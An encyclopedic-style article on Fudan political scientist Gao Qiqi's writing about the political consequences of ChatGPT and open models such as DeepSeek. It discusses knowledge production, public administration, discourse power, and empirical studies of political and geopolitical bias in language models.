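# Gao Qiqi on ChatGPT, large language models and their political consequences

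## Gao Qiqi and his articles on GPT

Gao Qiqi (高奇琦) is a Chinese political scientist and professor at Fudan University in Shanghai. Since 2023 he has published a series of articles in Chinese journals on the political consequences of ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, and of GPT, the family of language models behind it. He examines how such models affect the production of knowledge, the values people absorb from their answers, the authority of governments and the balance between states. His 2025 work compares GPT with the models that the Chinese developer DeepSeek lets anyone download.

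### Career

The earliest firm date for Gao's involvement in AI policy is 17 June 2019, when a committee of experts under China's Ministry of Science and Technology published eight principles for "responsible AI". According to New America's *Translation* (2019), a Washington think tank's annotated English version of the text, the ministry had set up the committee that March to research policy and look for areas of international cooperation. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University chaired it. Gao, then at East China University of Political Science and Law in Shanghai, was one of seven members, alongside other academics and two people from the companies JD.com and Megvii. The principles are the committee's and not Gao's own, but two of them reappear in his later articles. One is that developers should avoid monopolies over data and platforms. The other is that there should be an international consensus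 on AI norms that respects each country's own way of governing the technology.

A less official source, an undated author biography from the Dutch bookseller Donner, describes him as director of that university's Institute of Political Science and of a second institute for artificial intelligence and big-data indices. (Donner also puts the national committee at eight members.) The biography credits him with planning two indices, one of states' participation in global governance and one of national governance. So he seems to have come to ChatGPT from work on measuring governance, which is a little surprising given how he later wrote about it.

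Gao was at Fudan University by 9 September 2025, the date of a staff-site entry, *加快数字化发展与建设数字中国的政治保障研究* (Fudan University, 2025), that lists him as a professor and doctoral supervisor in the School of International Relations and Public Affairs, with international politics as his discipline. The entry records a major project of the National Social Science Fund, dated 2018 to 2020, on the political safeguards for building a "Digital China", the government's programme for digitising the economy, administration and culture. A companion entry, *全面推进依法治国与国家治理现代化研究* (2025), records an earlier project on the rule of law and the modernisation of state governance. The exact date of his move to Fudan is unclear. *“系统-生活世界”视域下大模型时代的全球秩序* (in English, *Global Order in the Era of Large Models*; Ye and Gao, 2025) lists Gao at Fudan and Ye Wenjie as a doctoral student at Gao's former university.

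Fudan also houses the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG), which opened on 26 July 2025 with support from Shanghai's municipal government. Its website carries Gao's articles from 2025 and 2026. The centre aims to help narrow the gap in AI capacity between countries, and Ye and Gao hope DeepSeek will do much the same.

### How a large model is made

Chinese authors usually write *da moxing* ("large model") where English has "large language model". In *Survey and prospect of large language models*, Qin, Gu and colleagues (2025) define such a model as an artificial neural network, typically with billions of weights or more, trained on large amounts of unlabelled text. The weights are numbers that set how strongly each part of the network affects the next, and they store what the model has learned.

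Developers begin with pre-training. Ye and Gao describe how developers gather text from the web and other public sources, clean it and remove duplicates. The developers then run the text through the network piece by piece. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so the penalty is about 0.69 for a probability of 50 per cent and about 0.11 for 90 per cent. An algorithm shifts the weights slightly to lower the penalty, repeating this over an enormous body of text. At this stage the network gets no separate signal about what is true or decent. It learns grammar, facts and points of view together, in roughly the proportions in which they appear in the text.

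The result is good at continuing a text and unreliable at answering a question. To turn it into something like ChatGPT, developers tune it in two stages. First, in supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers and the developer trains the network further on them. Then, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the network's own answers, and the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict the ratings. The developer adjusts the first network's weights so that it produces answers the reward model scores highly. DeepSeek adopted a form of reinforcement learning that needs less computation. Its network generates a group of answers to the same question, and each answer counts as good or bad by comparison with the rest of the group, so the developer doesn't need a separate evaluating network.

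Human choices therefore shape both the selection of the text and the examples and ratings. Much of what Gao says about GPT and ideology depends on who makes those choices. Qin and colleagues, computer scientists with no political case to make, also count biased data among the technology's unsolved problems, along with heavy use of computing power and "hallucination", the production of fluent but false statements.

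### Closed and open models

A model is closed if its developer keeps the weights instead of releasing them. Users send questions to the developer's computers and get answers back, and other companies can build on the model only by sending requests the same way, for a fee. Ye and Gao quote 3 US cents per thousand tokens sent and 6 cents per thousand received, GPT-4's price at its launch in 2023. OpenAI did not release that model's code, weights or training data.

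Anyone can download an open model's weights, run them on their own machines and adapt them, though how freely they may adapt them depends on the licence. Ye and Gao compare DeepSeek with Llama, the model family of the American company Meta. Meta lets individuals and small firms use Llama free of charge but requires very large companies to obtain a commercial licence. DeepSeek uses the MIT licence, a short, standard software licence that requires little more than keeping the original copyright notice. Ye and Gao point out that a company may even build a closed model on top of DeepSeek. They rightly take this as a sign that DeepSeek is the more open of the two, but it also means that later versions of an openly released model don't have to be open.

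Ye and Gao write in places as if researchers everywhere could study the training data of DeepSeek and similar models along with the weights. DeepSeek has published weights and papers on its methods, so outsiders can retune the model and question it at length, but it has not published the text on which it trained the model. Part of the complaint against GPT is that its values come from data outsiders cannot inspect, so some of the complaint applies to DeepSeek too.

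Ye and Gao also emphasize a simpler kind of adaptation, in which a user connects a local copy of the model to a store of their own documents. A search program finds the passages closest in meaning to the question and adds them to the model's input. This is useful, and a university or ministry can do it without sending anything abroad. However, it does not change the model's weights, so any leanings from pre-training remain.

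### Discourse power

"Discourse power" translates *huayuquan* (话语权). The last syllable, *quan*, can mean either a power or a right, so the word covers both the right to speak and the power to influence others by speaking. In Chinese political writing it is the ability to set the terms, facts and values that others use to discuss an issue. A state with discourse power over climate policy, for instance, need not win every argument, because the other parties already use its categories and figures. Chinese authors tend to treat discourse power as something a country ought to have and may be short of, though the phrase can sound like an accusation to an English reader.

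Gao writes about discourse power both within China and internationally. In *计算政治学的方法论创新、议题拓展与共同体建设*, an article on the methods and topics of computational political science, Gao (2026) ties research on online culture to holding discourse power in "ideological work", the official name for guiding what the public believes. In their article on the international setting, Ye and Gao argue that open models would give developing countries more discourse power in AI governance, so that they help write rules they now only accept. Both uses of the term rest on a view of knowledge close to that of the French theorist Michel Foucault, whom Ye and Gao cite for the idea that power produces knowledge and knowledge reproduces power.

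### The articles from 2023 to 2026

Gao wrote about digital politics before he turned to GPT. His article in *Social Sciences in China* (中国社会科学, 2023, no. 1) was about the state's digital capability, and he refers back to it when he observes that internet platforms are far ahead of the state in talent and in their grasp of new technology.

Three of Gao's articles on GPT appeared in 2023. The one in *Modern Publishing* (no. 3) is about how GPT changes the order of knowledge and, with it, the political order. It uses the term deep mediatisation, which in media sociology means the stage at which digital media run through all of social life. Ye and Gao cite the article for the claim that GPT shapes people from within, because they use it to express their own needs. In *Contemporary World* (no. 5), Gao proposes governing the technology globally through a framework he calls technological multilateralism.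 He later cites this article for the dangers he sees in more general AI, namely unemployment, disorder and loss of control. The article in the journal of Shanghai Jiao Tong University (no. 6) is about GPT and the production of knowledge in the humanities and social sciences.

In 2024 Gao gave the state more prominence. His article in *Tianjin Social Sciences* (2024, no. 1) considers equality and sovereignty in the age of large models. It starts from the American philosopher Michael Walzer's idea of "complex equality", which holds that an advantage in one sphere of life, such as money, should not bring advantages in all the others. Ye and Gao cite the article where they urge developing countries to unite and form a large-model force of their own. In his 2026 article, Gao expresses the underlying worry more concretely by asking whose large model a country's people are using if its own firms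 cannot build one, and whether its government can supervise that model.

Gao then took up the dispute between open and closed models in an article with Zhang Haomiao in the journal of Shanghai University (2024, no. 5). They link the dispute to alignment, the task of making a model act in accordance with human values. Ye and Gao cite that article for the view that open development is democratic in character, since no single person or organisation runs it. The article in the journal of Shanxi University (2025, no. 1) is about how different parties could govern large models by consensus. Its key term is intersubjectivity, which in philosophy means what people come to share by dealing with one another as equals. Ye and Gao bring these topics together in their article in the journal of Hohai University (2025, no. 5), where they ask how GPT, as a closed model, and DeepSeek, as an open one, affect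 the global order.

In his January 2026 article, Gao asks how computational political science can establish itself, now that China's 2024 catalogue of academic disciplines has made it a new branch of political science. He treats large models both as a research tool and as a topic under digital sovereignty, the first of nine areas he proposes for study.

### What kind of writing this is

The article with Ye is theoretical and draws almost entirely on Western theory. Ye and Gao take from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas the contrast between "system", the sphere run by money and administrative power, and "lifeworld", the sphere of shared meaning that people reach by talking. They assign GPT to the system and DeepSeek to the lifeworld. They also associate GPT with Gilles Deleuze's tree and Jean-François Lyotard's grand narratives, and DeepSeek with Deleuze's rhizome and Lyotard's small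 narratives. Ye and Gao report no experiment, survey or test of either model. Their facts come from press reports, industry analyses and other scholars' studies.

Using theory this way helps sort things but does little to test whether the sorting is right. For example, Ye and Gao present similarity search, the document look-up described above, as a technical embodiment of Hans-Georg Gadamer's "fusion of horizons", in which people's outlooks change and join as they come to understand each other. But a similarity search compares lists of numbers and returns the nearest passages. It can work without anyone's outlook changing, and a company could attach the same search to a closed model.

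Gao defends speculation as a method. He writes that many of the upheavals AI may bring have not happened yet, so the usual empirical methods have no facts or data to work on, and that the questions are too important to ignore. He proposes "exploratory speculation", which reasons forward from political philosophy, and "imaginative narrative", a realistic account of a future that has not arrived. This defence seems reasonable for mass unemployment or machines beyond human control, but it is weaker for claims about models already in use. Researchers can test whether GPT's answers favour American positions, or whether its users' opinions shift. Speculation can also slip into assertion, as when Gao writes in the same article that ChatGPT already shows features of consciousness to some degree. The only reference near that sentence is a television interview with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton.

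Gao wants political scientists to train forecasting models on decades of coded news reports, tune open models for their own field and simulate policies with many artificial agents, so none of this comes from hostility to data. His article with Ye doesn't use any of these methods.

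## Effects inside a country: knowledge production and public administration

Gao's central claim about knowledge, made in his 2023 article on the humanities and social sciences, is that GPT changes who produces it and how fast. Scholars in these fields mostly read, compare and write texts, so a machine that writes comes closer to the core of their work than earlier software did. A statistics package was of little use to someone who didn't know which test to run, and a search engine left all the reading to the user. GPT can answer an untrained person's question with a literature review, a research plan and a draft.

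### Mass scholarship and knowledge populism

In the article's abstract, Gao calls this prospect *xuezhe dazhonghua*, or mass scholarship, meaning that anyone may come to do a scholar's work with GPT. He also sees a gap between this possibility and reality, which a hypothetical example can illustrate.

Suppose a retired bus driver wants to know whether free bus travel for people over 65 leads them to visit the doctor more often. With a model's help, the driver has a twenty-page study by the evening. It concludes that the policy adds one visit a year per older resident, because clinic visits rose from 4.0 to 5.0 in cities with free travel. But visits also rose from 4.0 to 4.8 in cities that kept their fares, perhaps because new clinics were opening everywhere. A better estimate of the effect is (5.0 − 4.0) − (4.8 − 4.0) = 0.2 visits, a fifth of the study's figure. Even this estimate assumes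 that visits would have risen by the same amount in both groups of cities without the policy. A good model in 2026 may well point this out unprompted. The driver still has to judge whether the cities are comparable and whether the literature review describes its sources accurately.

In *缺乏知识图谱构建能力的ChatGPT*, the Fudan philosopher Xu Yingjin (2023) gives a reason why this gap is hard to close. He argues that using ChatGPT well in research takes an expert's grasp of how the parts of a field fit together, because only someone with that grasp can check the model's reasoning and pick out what matters in a long answer. Most of his examples are fluent falsehoods. When the computational biologist Sun Siqi asked for recent papers on RNA folding, ChatGPT gave a false account of how one program had beaten another in a prediction contest. It also gave Xu invented book titles for the Japanese philosopher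 Nishida Kitarō. Models have improved a great deal since then, and many now search the web and link to their sources, which makes invented references easier to catch. It is harder for a layperson to notice when a real reference doesn't support the claim.

Xu also mentions a New York law firm that a judge fined after its lawyers relied on legal material ChatGPT had made up. The lawyers were working in their own field, so whether work done with GPT is sound depends at least as much on whether anyone checks the result as on whether the user is a scholar or a member of the public.

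Gao associates mass scholarship with the risk of "knowledge populism". In political science, populism usually means setting a virtuous people against a self-serving elite, so the term most likely means that claims gain authority over scholars' findings because many people believe them, whether or not anyone has tested them. In the bus example, the figure of one extra visit might spread through residents' groups until a local official quotes it, while a transport economist's objection looks like snobbery.

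This would not obviously be worse than the present arrangement. Lay authors know things that scholars miss (the driver may know that the free buses don't stop near the clinic), and universities also produce plenty of weak studies. The stronger worry is that there may be too few competent reviewers. If the number of studies grows tenfold and the number of reviewers stays the same, they must either give each study a tenth of the time or leave nine in ten unread.

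### The five forecasts

Gao predicts that quantitative research will spread, GPT will become the researcher's new mentor, and interdisciplinary work will get easier. Gao also expects researchers' main work to shift from creating to selecting, and says people's own capacity for new ideas may weaken.

Other Chinese scholars also expect the move from creating to selecting, though they argue for it rather than measure it. Lou, in *The Transformation of Knowledge Production, Interpretation, and Distribution Mechanisms*, expects scholars who use DeepSeek to act as "dispatcher" and "gatekeeper" of the knowledge it generates. Zhang Yaoming (2025), in *AI 與學術期刊*, expects something similar of journal editors, who must learn to recognise papers written by AI and will spend more time managing work done jointly with machines. Both descriptions resemble Gao's "selecting", but Lou also treats the machine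 as a partner in creation, so the division of labour is less clear than in Gao's account.

A researcher who only chooses among a model's answers is stuck when all of them are wrong. In an example from Xu's article, the computational biologist Sun Siqi told ChatGPT that a company had made 3 million this year and lost 5 million last year, then asked how much it had made this year. One version of the answer was a loss of 2 million and another was a profit of 8 million, although the question itself gave the right figure, 3 million. Newer models should manage this question easily, but choosing among answers still has the same limitation.

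The evidence for GPT as a mentor consists of cases. Sun also asked ChatGPT how to improve AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. ChatGPT correctly answered that the program is weak on proteins made of several chains and on proteins that sit in cell membranes. When Sun asked about extending the program to RNA, ChatGPT answered that this would need more steps and that there were far fewer known structures to train on, and it suggested building up the data first. Sun's team found its advice much like that of human scientists. Such advice would be useful to a doctoral student, but Sun is the same researcher who got the false account of the prediction contest, and a student is less likely than Sun to notice when the advice is wrong.

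The RNA case is also relevant to interdisciplinary research. Sun suggested applying a method for one kind of molecule to another, and ChatGPT described what that would involve. Xu concluded that the model was better at breadth than at identifying the core of a problem, and he suggested training a Chinese model on decades of journals from every field so that it could advise on interdisciplinary work. Zhang Yaoming goes further and counts AlphaFold and AI-assisted theorem proving as cases in which AI has already broken down barriers between disciplines. These examples come from the natural sciences and mathematics. It is an open question whether GPT helps a sociologist do better work in law or only write about it more confidently.

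The predicted spread of quantitative work is untested, but the mechanism is plausible. Xu reports that a Fudan chemist described a program's inputs and outputs to ChatGPT and got usable code that a programmer had to correct only slightly. This removes one obstacle for scholars who can't code. Hong and Wang (2024), in *ChatGPT 与大模型将对经济学研究范式产生什么影响?*, expect large models to end the opposition between qualitative and quantitative analysis in economics. They emphasize the "curse of dimensionality", the rapid growth in the data needed as a researcher adds variables. If each variable has ten possible values, two variables give a hundred combinations and six give a million, so most combinations never occur in the data. Large models cope with this better than traditional methods, and they can also turn speeches or interviews into data. But Hong and Wang's claim is also a forecast, and economics was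 already heavily quantitative. A fair test would compare the share of quantitative articles in Chinese journals of, say, politics and history before and after 2022.

Gao's fear that people's own capacity for new ideas may weaken would take longer to test. Work done with AI can't show what researchers can do without it, so someone would have to take two similar groups, let only one use a model for a year, and then ask both to develop ideas unaided. If Gao is right, this weakening would also undermine the move to selecting among a machine's ideas, because people who no longer form their own may become poor judges of them.

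### "Intelligent" humanities and social sciences

Gao responds by proposing a new field, the "intelligent" humanities and social sciences, in which scholars use GPT as a tool and also study it as an object. For example, a historian might use a model as a tool to sort ten thousand petitions to an imperial court by grievance. The same historian could study models as objects by asking several of them to explain a rebellion, then comparing their answers with the archive to see what they leave out.

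The two should be kept together because a model's errors can pass into the research findings. If the model tends to label complaints about taxes as complaints about corruption, the historian's table of grievances will contain that error, and nobody will find it without studying the model. Lou names inaccurate information, biased data and rigid patterns of output as the main problems with DeepSeek in the humanities, and each of these can affect findings in the same way. Hong and Wang also close with the limits of AI as a research method. Gao's proposal goes further by making the behaviour of models a standing subject of research.

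### Inner mediatisation

Gao's article in *Modern Publishing* covers the wider public, not only scholars. Gao uses the term "inner mediatisation" to describe how GPT influences people from within, through the thoughts and needs they use it to express. Ye and Gao add that this makes users more readily absorb the values in its output.

A tenant might ask GPT for a letter about a broken boiler, knowing only that the flat is cold and the landlord rude. GPT drafts the letter in terms of breach of contract and compensation, though it could equally have suggested mediation by the neighbourhood committee. The tenant signs it and perhaps thinks of the dispute as contractual from then on. Because the letter is in the tenant's own name and serves the tenant's own purpose, the tenant has less reason to resist its framing than that of a newspaper editorial, which readers can recognise as somebody else's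 opinion. Ye and Gao also argue that conversation reveals more private information than earlier software collected, which lets the output fit each user's preferences more and more closely and makes the user dependent on it. What users type may also become training data for later models.

The article's title links the order of knowledge to the political order. An order of knowledge is the settled pattern of who produces knowledge, who certifies it and whom people believe. Governments rely on that pattern because statistical offices, textbooks and expert committees settle many facts before political argument begins. According to Ye and Gao, GPT moves knowledge production from the academic elite into the everyday life of the masses, while the companies behind it control the model's design and the leanings of its data. If citizens come to take their facts from a model, some of the authority of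 universities and ministries passes to the company that trained it. When that company is foreign, Ye and Gao expect its model to spread foreign values as well.

This is in slight tension with mass scholarship. Knowledge populism implies too many voices and no agreed judge, whereas inner mediatisation implies that everyone will sound like the same few models. Both can happen at once if millions of people write with one model, since they would produce many separate texts with similar assumptions. But the remedies differ. More reviewers would help against unchecked claims but do little about shared assumptions, for which a choice of models would be more useful.

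Like Gao, Lungu (2025), writing from a Romanian university, argues in *Large Language Models as Revolutionary Media Objects* that language models produce "deep mediatization", as part of the infrastructure of digital capitalism. Lungu's argument is also theoretical, so the agreement gives some support to the concept but very little to the causal claim. Testing that claim would mean having some people write about an issue with a slanted model and others write alone, and comparing the two groups' opinions before the exercise and a month after it.

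### GPT in public administration

Gao does not explain in any confirmed text what officials and citizens gain from GPT in government offices, or what the state risks by using it there. Zang and Zhang (2026), in *手段与目的之间* ("Between Means and Ends"), cite his 2023 article on a "Great Transformation 2.0", whose title echoes Karl Polanyi's book on the rise of market society. They cite it for the warning that public bodies which pursue innovation without a strategic focus become absorbed in the technology, waste resources and fall into "creative destruction". Economists generally use that phrase for new firms displacing old ones, often with approval. A government office has no competitor waiting to take over its duties, so nothing new may replace what the public loses.

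Zhou Zhibo, a legal scholar in Tianjin, was more hopeful about the technology itself. In *ChatGPT 模型引入我国数字政府建设*, Zhou (2023) expected ChatGPT to make digital government friendlier, more efficient and more intelligent, and to break down barriers between departments. He cited a 2020 finding that only 22 per cent of government digital platforms offered features such as accessible browsing, translation or dialogue. He also warned that using the model could expose state data to a foreign company, let commercial interests intrude on public power and lead to the misuse of citizens' data. His most concrete worry was that an agency might blame the model for a bad decision. The law has no obvious way to hold a model administratively responsible. Zhou recalled a scandal over missed breast-cancer screenings in England, in which two health bodies and the software contractor each blamed the others. He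 proposed that the agency bear administrative liability and the supplier civil liability.

CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, reported in its *Research Report on Governance Modernization in the Digital Age* (2023) that Chinese government use of large models was still at an early stage at the end of that year. It counted at least 56 suppliers of large-model products for government and expected the technology to relieve telephone hotlines in particular. Calls to Beijing's 12345 line had risen from 11.04 million in 2020 to 75.92 million in 2022, and 88 per cent of the 2022 calls were simple requests for information or advice.

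Zang and Zhang studied that hotline after the city began using generative AI to sort complaints and send them to the responsible office. In an interview in May 2025, an official at the city's data bureau said that the model now placed complaints on the map and that dispatch had become more accurate. But the system could not determine whether the local office had the legal power to act. Problems were often visible only to offices without the authority to deal with them. The deputy head of one subdistrict gave the example of an alley where parking is banned. The technology detects a car parked there, but it doesn't help weigh the ban against shop deliveries or a resident's trip to hospital.

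The city judged local offices by their rates of response, resolution and satisfaction, so better dispatch could lower their scores by sending them more complaints they couldn't solve. Zang and Zhang describe exhausted staff, callers coached to give favourable ratings and complaints steered away from the hotline so that they wouldn't count. Beijing has since tried to fix this more with rules than with software. The first office to receive a complaint may not pass it on, and each month the city chooses a type of recurring problem for departments to solve together.

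The study rests on one city and a few quoted interviews, and it gives no figure for the gain in accuracy. Still, it is evidence against Zhou's hope that a model would break down the barriers between departments, since in Beijing those barriers were partly legal and better sorting did not remove them. It also complicates his fear about blame. Local offices could hardly claim that the model had erred, because it had often sent the complaint to the right place, yet they were held responsible for problems they had no power to fix. Gao's warning about technology without a strategic focus fits the early phase of the reform better than the later phase, when the city kept the technology and changed its procedures.

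## Ideology, discourse power and international competition

Gao's international argument starts from the fact that most governments whose citizens use GPT do not control the model. Beijing, by contrast, could change the procedures around its hotline because the city ran it. Ye and Gao make the argument most fully in their 2025 article, which applies Habermas's social theory to relations between states.

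### System and lifeworld

Habermas distinguishes two ways a society coordinates what its members do. In the system, which consists of the economy and the state administration, money and power coordinate people's actions. A shopper and a supermarket need to agree only on the price, and a tax office doesn't have to persuade each taxpayer. People in the system follow instrumental reason, choosing efficient means to a given end. The lifeworld is the stock of shared meanings, norms and identities that people draw on and renew when they talk to one another. Three sisters deciding how to look after their father have to offer reasons the others can accept. Habermas calls this communicative reason.

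He accepts the system itself, since a modern society is too big to run on conversation. But he objects when money and administrative power take over matters that people can only settle by reaching an understanding, and he calls this the colonisation of the lifeworld. If an insurer used a points table to decide what the father needed, the sisters would get a quick answer but might lose the habit of working such things out.

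Ye and Gao extend the theory from single societies to the world. They argue that GPT is becoming a global "digital system" with a technical half, which works through data, computing power and algorithms, and a cultural half, which works through the production of knowledge. In their account, charging by the token puts knowledge under the influence of money, and answers that look objective replace discussion between cultures.

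But GPT, though a costly product from a dominant firm, counts as colonisation in Habermas's sense only if its answers replace understandings that people would otherwise have reached among themselves. His theory can't be used to determine whether this happens, so the argument depends on factual claims about what goes into GPT and how it affects its users.

### The argument against GPT

Ye and Gao do not number their claims, but the argument comes to this:

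1. OpenAI trains GPT mostly on English text.
2. The values in that text reach GPT's answers.
3. Users absorb those values.
4. Other societies cannot correct the values, because OpenAI keeps the weights closed.
5. American firms hold the computing power needed to build a rival, and American export controls help them keep it.

They conclude that GPT extends American technological and cultural hegemony. They take "hegemony" from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, who used it to mean a group's ability to win others' consent through ideas, morals and education.

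Ye and Gao use the term "one-way acculturation" to describe how the cultural part is supposed to work. They borrow it from Qin Yaqing, who studied how Chinese theories of international relations developed. It means that one culture's knowledge shapes the knowledge another culture produces, with no influence in the other direction. A Kenyan teacher might ask GPT for a lesson on land ownership and get one that treats individual title deeds as the normal case and communal ownership as an exception. That would be one-way acculturation, provided that nothing Kenyan teachers write ever changes the model.

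Ye and Gao call the resulting domination "knowledge imperialism". Herbert Schiller, who coined "cultural imperialism", described how a dominant centre attracts, forces or bribes a society's ruling groups into adapting that society to the centre's values. According to Ye and Gao, this older form worked through scholars, literature and the media. They say GPT brings it into ordinary life because people now produce knowledge with the model themselves, which Gao's earlier article called "inner mediatisation". They divide what English calls "intellectual imperialism" into "academic imperialism", which is the work of elites, and "knowledge imperialism", which GPT carries out through the public.

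### English text and American values

Ye and Gao base their account of the training text on public information about GPT-3, an older model whose main sources were web pages, Reddit, the English Wikipedia, the code site GitHub, and books and journals. They add that Chinese text is scarce in the main training collections and often of poor quality. This is probably right, but OpenAI doesn't publish the data for its later models, so outsiders can't say how much of it is English today. English text is also not the same as American opinion, since it includes Indian newspapers, Nigerian novels and much of the harshest criticism of American foreign policy.

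Ye and Gao cite *More human than human* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues, 2023) to show that values influence a model's answers. Motoki and colleagues gave ChatGPT the 62 statements of the Political Compass, an online questionnaire with four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" (0) to "strongly agree" (3). ChatGPT answered with no role, as an average Democrat and as an average Republican. Because its answers vary between attempts, they repeated each version 100 times, with the statements in random order, and averaged the results. On one statement, the averages were 1.87 with no role, 2.35 as a Democrat and 1.01 as a Republican.

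They then fitted a line across all the statements: default answer = β₀ + β₁ × answer in the role. With both sets of answers standardized, β₁ is their correlation, which is 1 when they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.96 for the Democrat and −0.12 for the Republican, which is too close to zero to count as a relationship. On 62 politically neutral questions, the default answers agreed strongly with both roles, as expected.

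The University of East Anglia, where Motoki works, says the tests were run in spring 2023 on version 3.5 of ChatGPT. The university names two possible sources of the leaning: the training data, including anything the developers added to it, and an algorithm that amplifies what is already in the data. One weakness of the tests is that ChatGPT itself played the Democrat and the Republican, not always convincingly. When it played soldiers and businesspeople, groups that lean Republican, its answers did not line up as expected with those it gave as a Republican.

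The larger difficulty for Ye and Gao is that ChatGPT leaned to the left, and did so in other countries too. Its default answers correlated at 0.97 with those it gave when imitating a Lula supporter in Brazil, and at 0.98 with those it gave when imitating a Labour supporter in Britain. Many American voters would call that a bias against them, and it is little evidence of whether ChatGPT favours the United States over China.

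Early work on that question found that the slant depended on the language of the prompt and was not simply American. Researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions about political issues in China and the United States, in English and in simplified Chinese. The Chinese answers tended to favour China and were the least negative about its problems, while the English answers were much more critical of it. In each language, the model was less critical of the country associated with that language, so users in China and the United States were not absorbing the same values. *We're Cooked!* (2026) reports a similar result from Walker and Timoneda, who found GPT more conservative in the languages of conservative societies.

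The leanings also change between versions. Desmarais's *ChatGPT may be shifting ‘rightward’ in political bias, study finds* describes a Peking University study that put the 62 Political Compass questions to several ChatGPT models more than 3,000 times each. The answers were still on the "libertarian left", but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had moved significantly to the right over time. The researchers suggested new training data, interactions with users and updates as possible reasons. All of these results are now dated, and the figures for version 3.5 should not be applied to current models.

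### What tests in 2026 found

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, challenge the link between training text and values. They took open models from seven developers and compared each model's pre-trained version with the version tuned for conversation. Both versions chose between countries in paired scenarios, covering 28 pairs of countries in English, French and Chinese. The geopolitical bias came from the tuning rather than the pre-training text, and in six of the seven cases tuning moved the model towards its developer's own country or region. The French model Mistral became pro-French only when the questions were in French.

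This weakens Ye and Gao's account of the mechanism more than their suspicion of foreign models. If the slant comes from tuning, adding more Chinese text to the training data will not remove it, and the people who write the example answers and rating rules matter most. Chinese developers can tune a slant into a model as easily as American developers can. Bladon and Bent could not run the comparison on GPT's closed flagship models because it requires the untuned weights.

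This evidence better fits the argument of Huang and Yao (2023), scholars at Huaqiao University. In *A Reshaped World?*, they argued that discourse power belongs to whoever can influence a model's input and output preferences by setting its algorithms.

The evidence most favourable to Ye and Gao comes from *Geopolitical alignment* (2026). Researchers asked models to rate a policy and changed only the country endorsing it. Claude Sonnet, from the American company Anthropic, was the most sensitive to Chinese and Russian endorsement when the policy concerned security. Google's Gemini applied large penalties even to an economic policy. DeepSeek made little systematic distinction between endorsers when asked only for a number. A ministry that used one of the American models to screen proposals might mark some down because of who supported them.

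However, a model's slant doesn't always depend on where it was developed. In *PowerBench* (2026), researchers gave 24 models requests that would shift power from one party to another. When the parties came from opposite sides of the US-China divide, refusals depended partly on which side would gain. Swapping two neutral countries made no difference beyond chance. The bias ran in the same direction in American and Chinese models for every type of request, although the researchers had expected each model to favour its developer's country.

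This is compatible with what Bladon and Bent found, because they measured how far tuning moved a model from its starting point. A Chinese model can move towards China and still end up on the same side as an American one. Refusing a request is also a different task from choosing between two countries.

Sometimes it isn't clear what would count as unbiased. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 17 models' answers about Taiwan's sovereignty in Chinese and English. Fifteen were inconsistent between the two languages. GPT-5.2 got a perfect score in both, while Alibaba's Qwen3 Max scored 0 out of 10 in both, and every Chinese model failed. The scoring evidently treats Beijing's position as wrong. By that standard GPT-5.2 is highly reliable, but Ye and Gao could equally cite it as an American model that gives Chinese speakers a foreign view of Taiwan in their own language.

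### Whether users absorb the values

Ye and Gao write that GPT can lead users to feel positively about American foreign policy, and they cite an experiment by two Chinese scholars. Jia and Wang (2025) describe the experiment in *生成式人工智能对国际安全的影响*, an article on generative AI and international security. The experimenters chose 173 American actions between 1950 and 2024, including sanctions, vetoes at the UN Security Council, covert operations and wars. They gave ChatGPT an outline of each action, asked it to summarise the event and explain the motives, and compared the emotional tone of its answers with that of factual accounts. ChatGPT's versions made the actions look more legitimate and the opponents look worse than the factual accounts did.

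That is evidence that the text is slanted, but not that it changes its readers. Asking about a government's motives also invites ChatGPT to repeat the reasons that government gave. The 173 cases were all American, so we can't tell from them whether ChatGPT would describe a Russian or French intervention as favorably.

In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) studied what people wrote after ChatGPT became available, using 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 authors on Reddit's largest political forum. The data covered the three months before and after ChatGPT's release, with the same months a year earlier as a comparison. They scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by matching its vocabulary to speeches in Congress.

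After the release, liberal-leaning authors moved 0.0030 further in the liberal direction and conservative-leaning authors moved 0.0026 further in the conservative direction. The scores are so closely bunched that, by Wang and colleagues' calculation, a shift of this size would move a typical comment on either side into the most extreme 30 per cent of that side.

The conservatives moved further from the liberals, whereas absorbing ChatGPT's own leanings should have brought them closer. Users near the centre moved left only slightly. Wang and colleagues attribute the polarisation to replies that a detection program classed as written by ChatGPT, which tended to echo the posts they answered. Hostility fell over the same period.

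The study covers only the first three months, the detection program makes mistakes, and people can post a generated reply without believing it. Despite these limits, its findings are some evidence against the idea that one model pulls everyone towards its own values.

It also reveals a tension with Ye and Gao's claim that GPT increasingly tailors its answers to each user's preferences. A model that repeats users' existing views may make them dependent or more extreme, but it is poorly suited to converting them to another culture.

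Language models could still persuade their users. Motoki and colleagues cite 2023 work by Jakesch and colleagues in which slanted models influenced users' views. But the argument needs evidence that ordinary use, over months, moves people outside the United States towards American positions, and neither the 173 cases nor the Reddit data measure that.

### Closed weights and the people who tune them

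Ye and Gao are wrong to claim that GPT users cannot embed their own knowledge base and can only passively accept the model's output. Users of a closed model can attach documents, give it standing instructions and connect it to the same kind of document search that Ye and Gao recommend for DeepSeek. The Model Context Protocol, one of the tools they list for extending DeepSeek, comes from Anthropic, which makes closed models.

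Instructions can greatly change ChatGPT's answers. When Motoki and colleagues told it to answer as a radical Republican, the correlation with its default answers was −0.86, close to a complete reversal. They produced this change without access to the model's weights.

A weaker version of the premise is still true. Outsiders can't inspect a closed model's weights, retrain it as they like or keep a copy of a version they trust, and the developer can change or withdraw the model at any time. Most people also never change the default settings. A university in Jakarta can adapt GPT for its own staff but can't change the answers everyone else in Indonesia gets from it.

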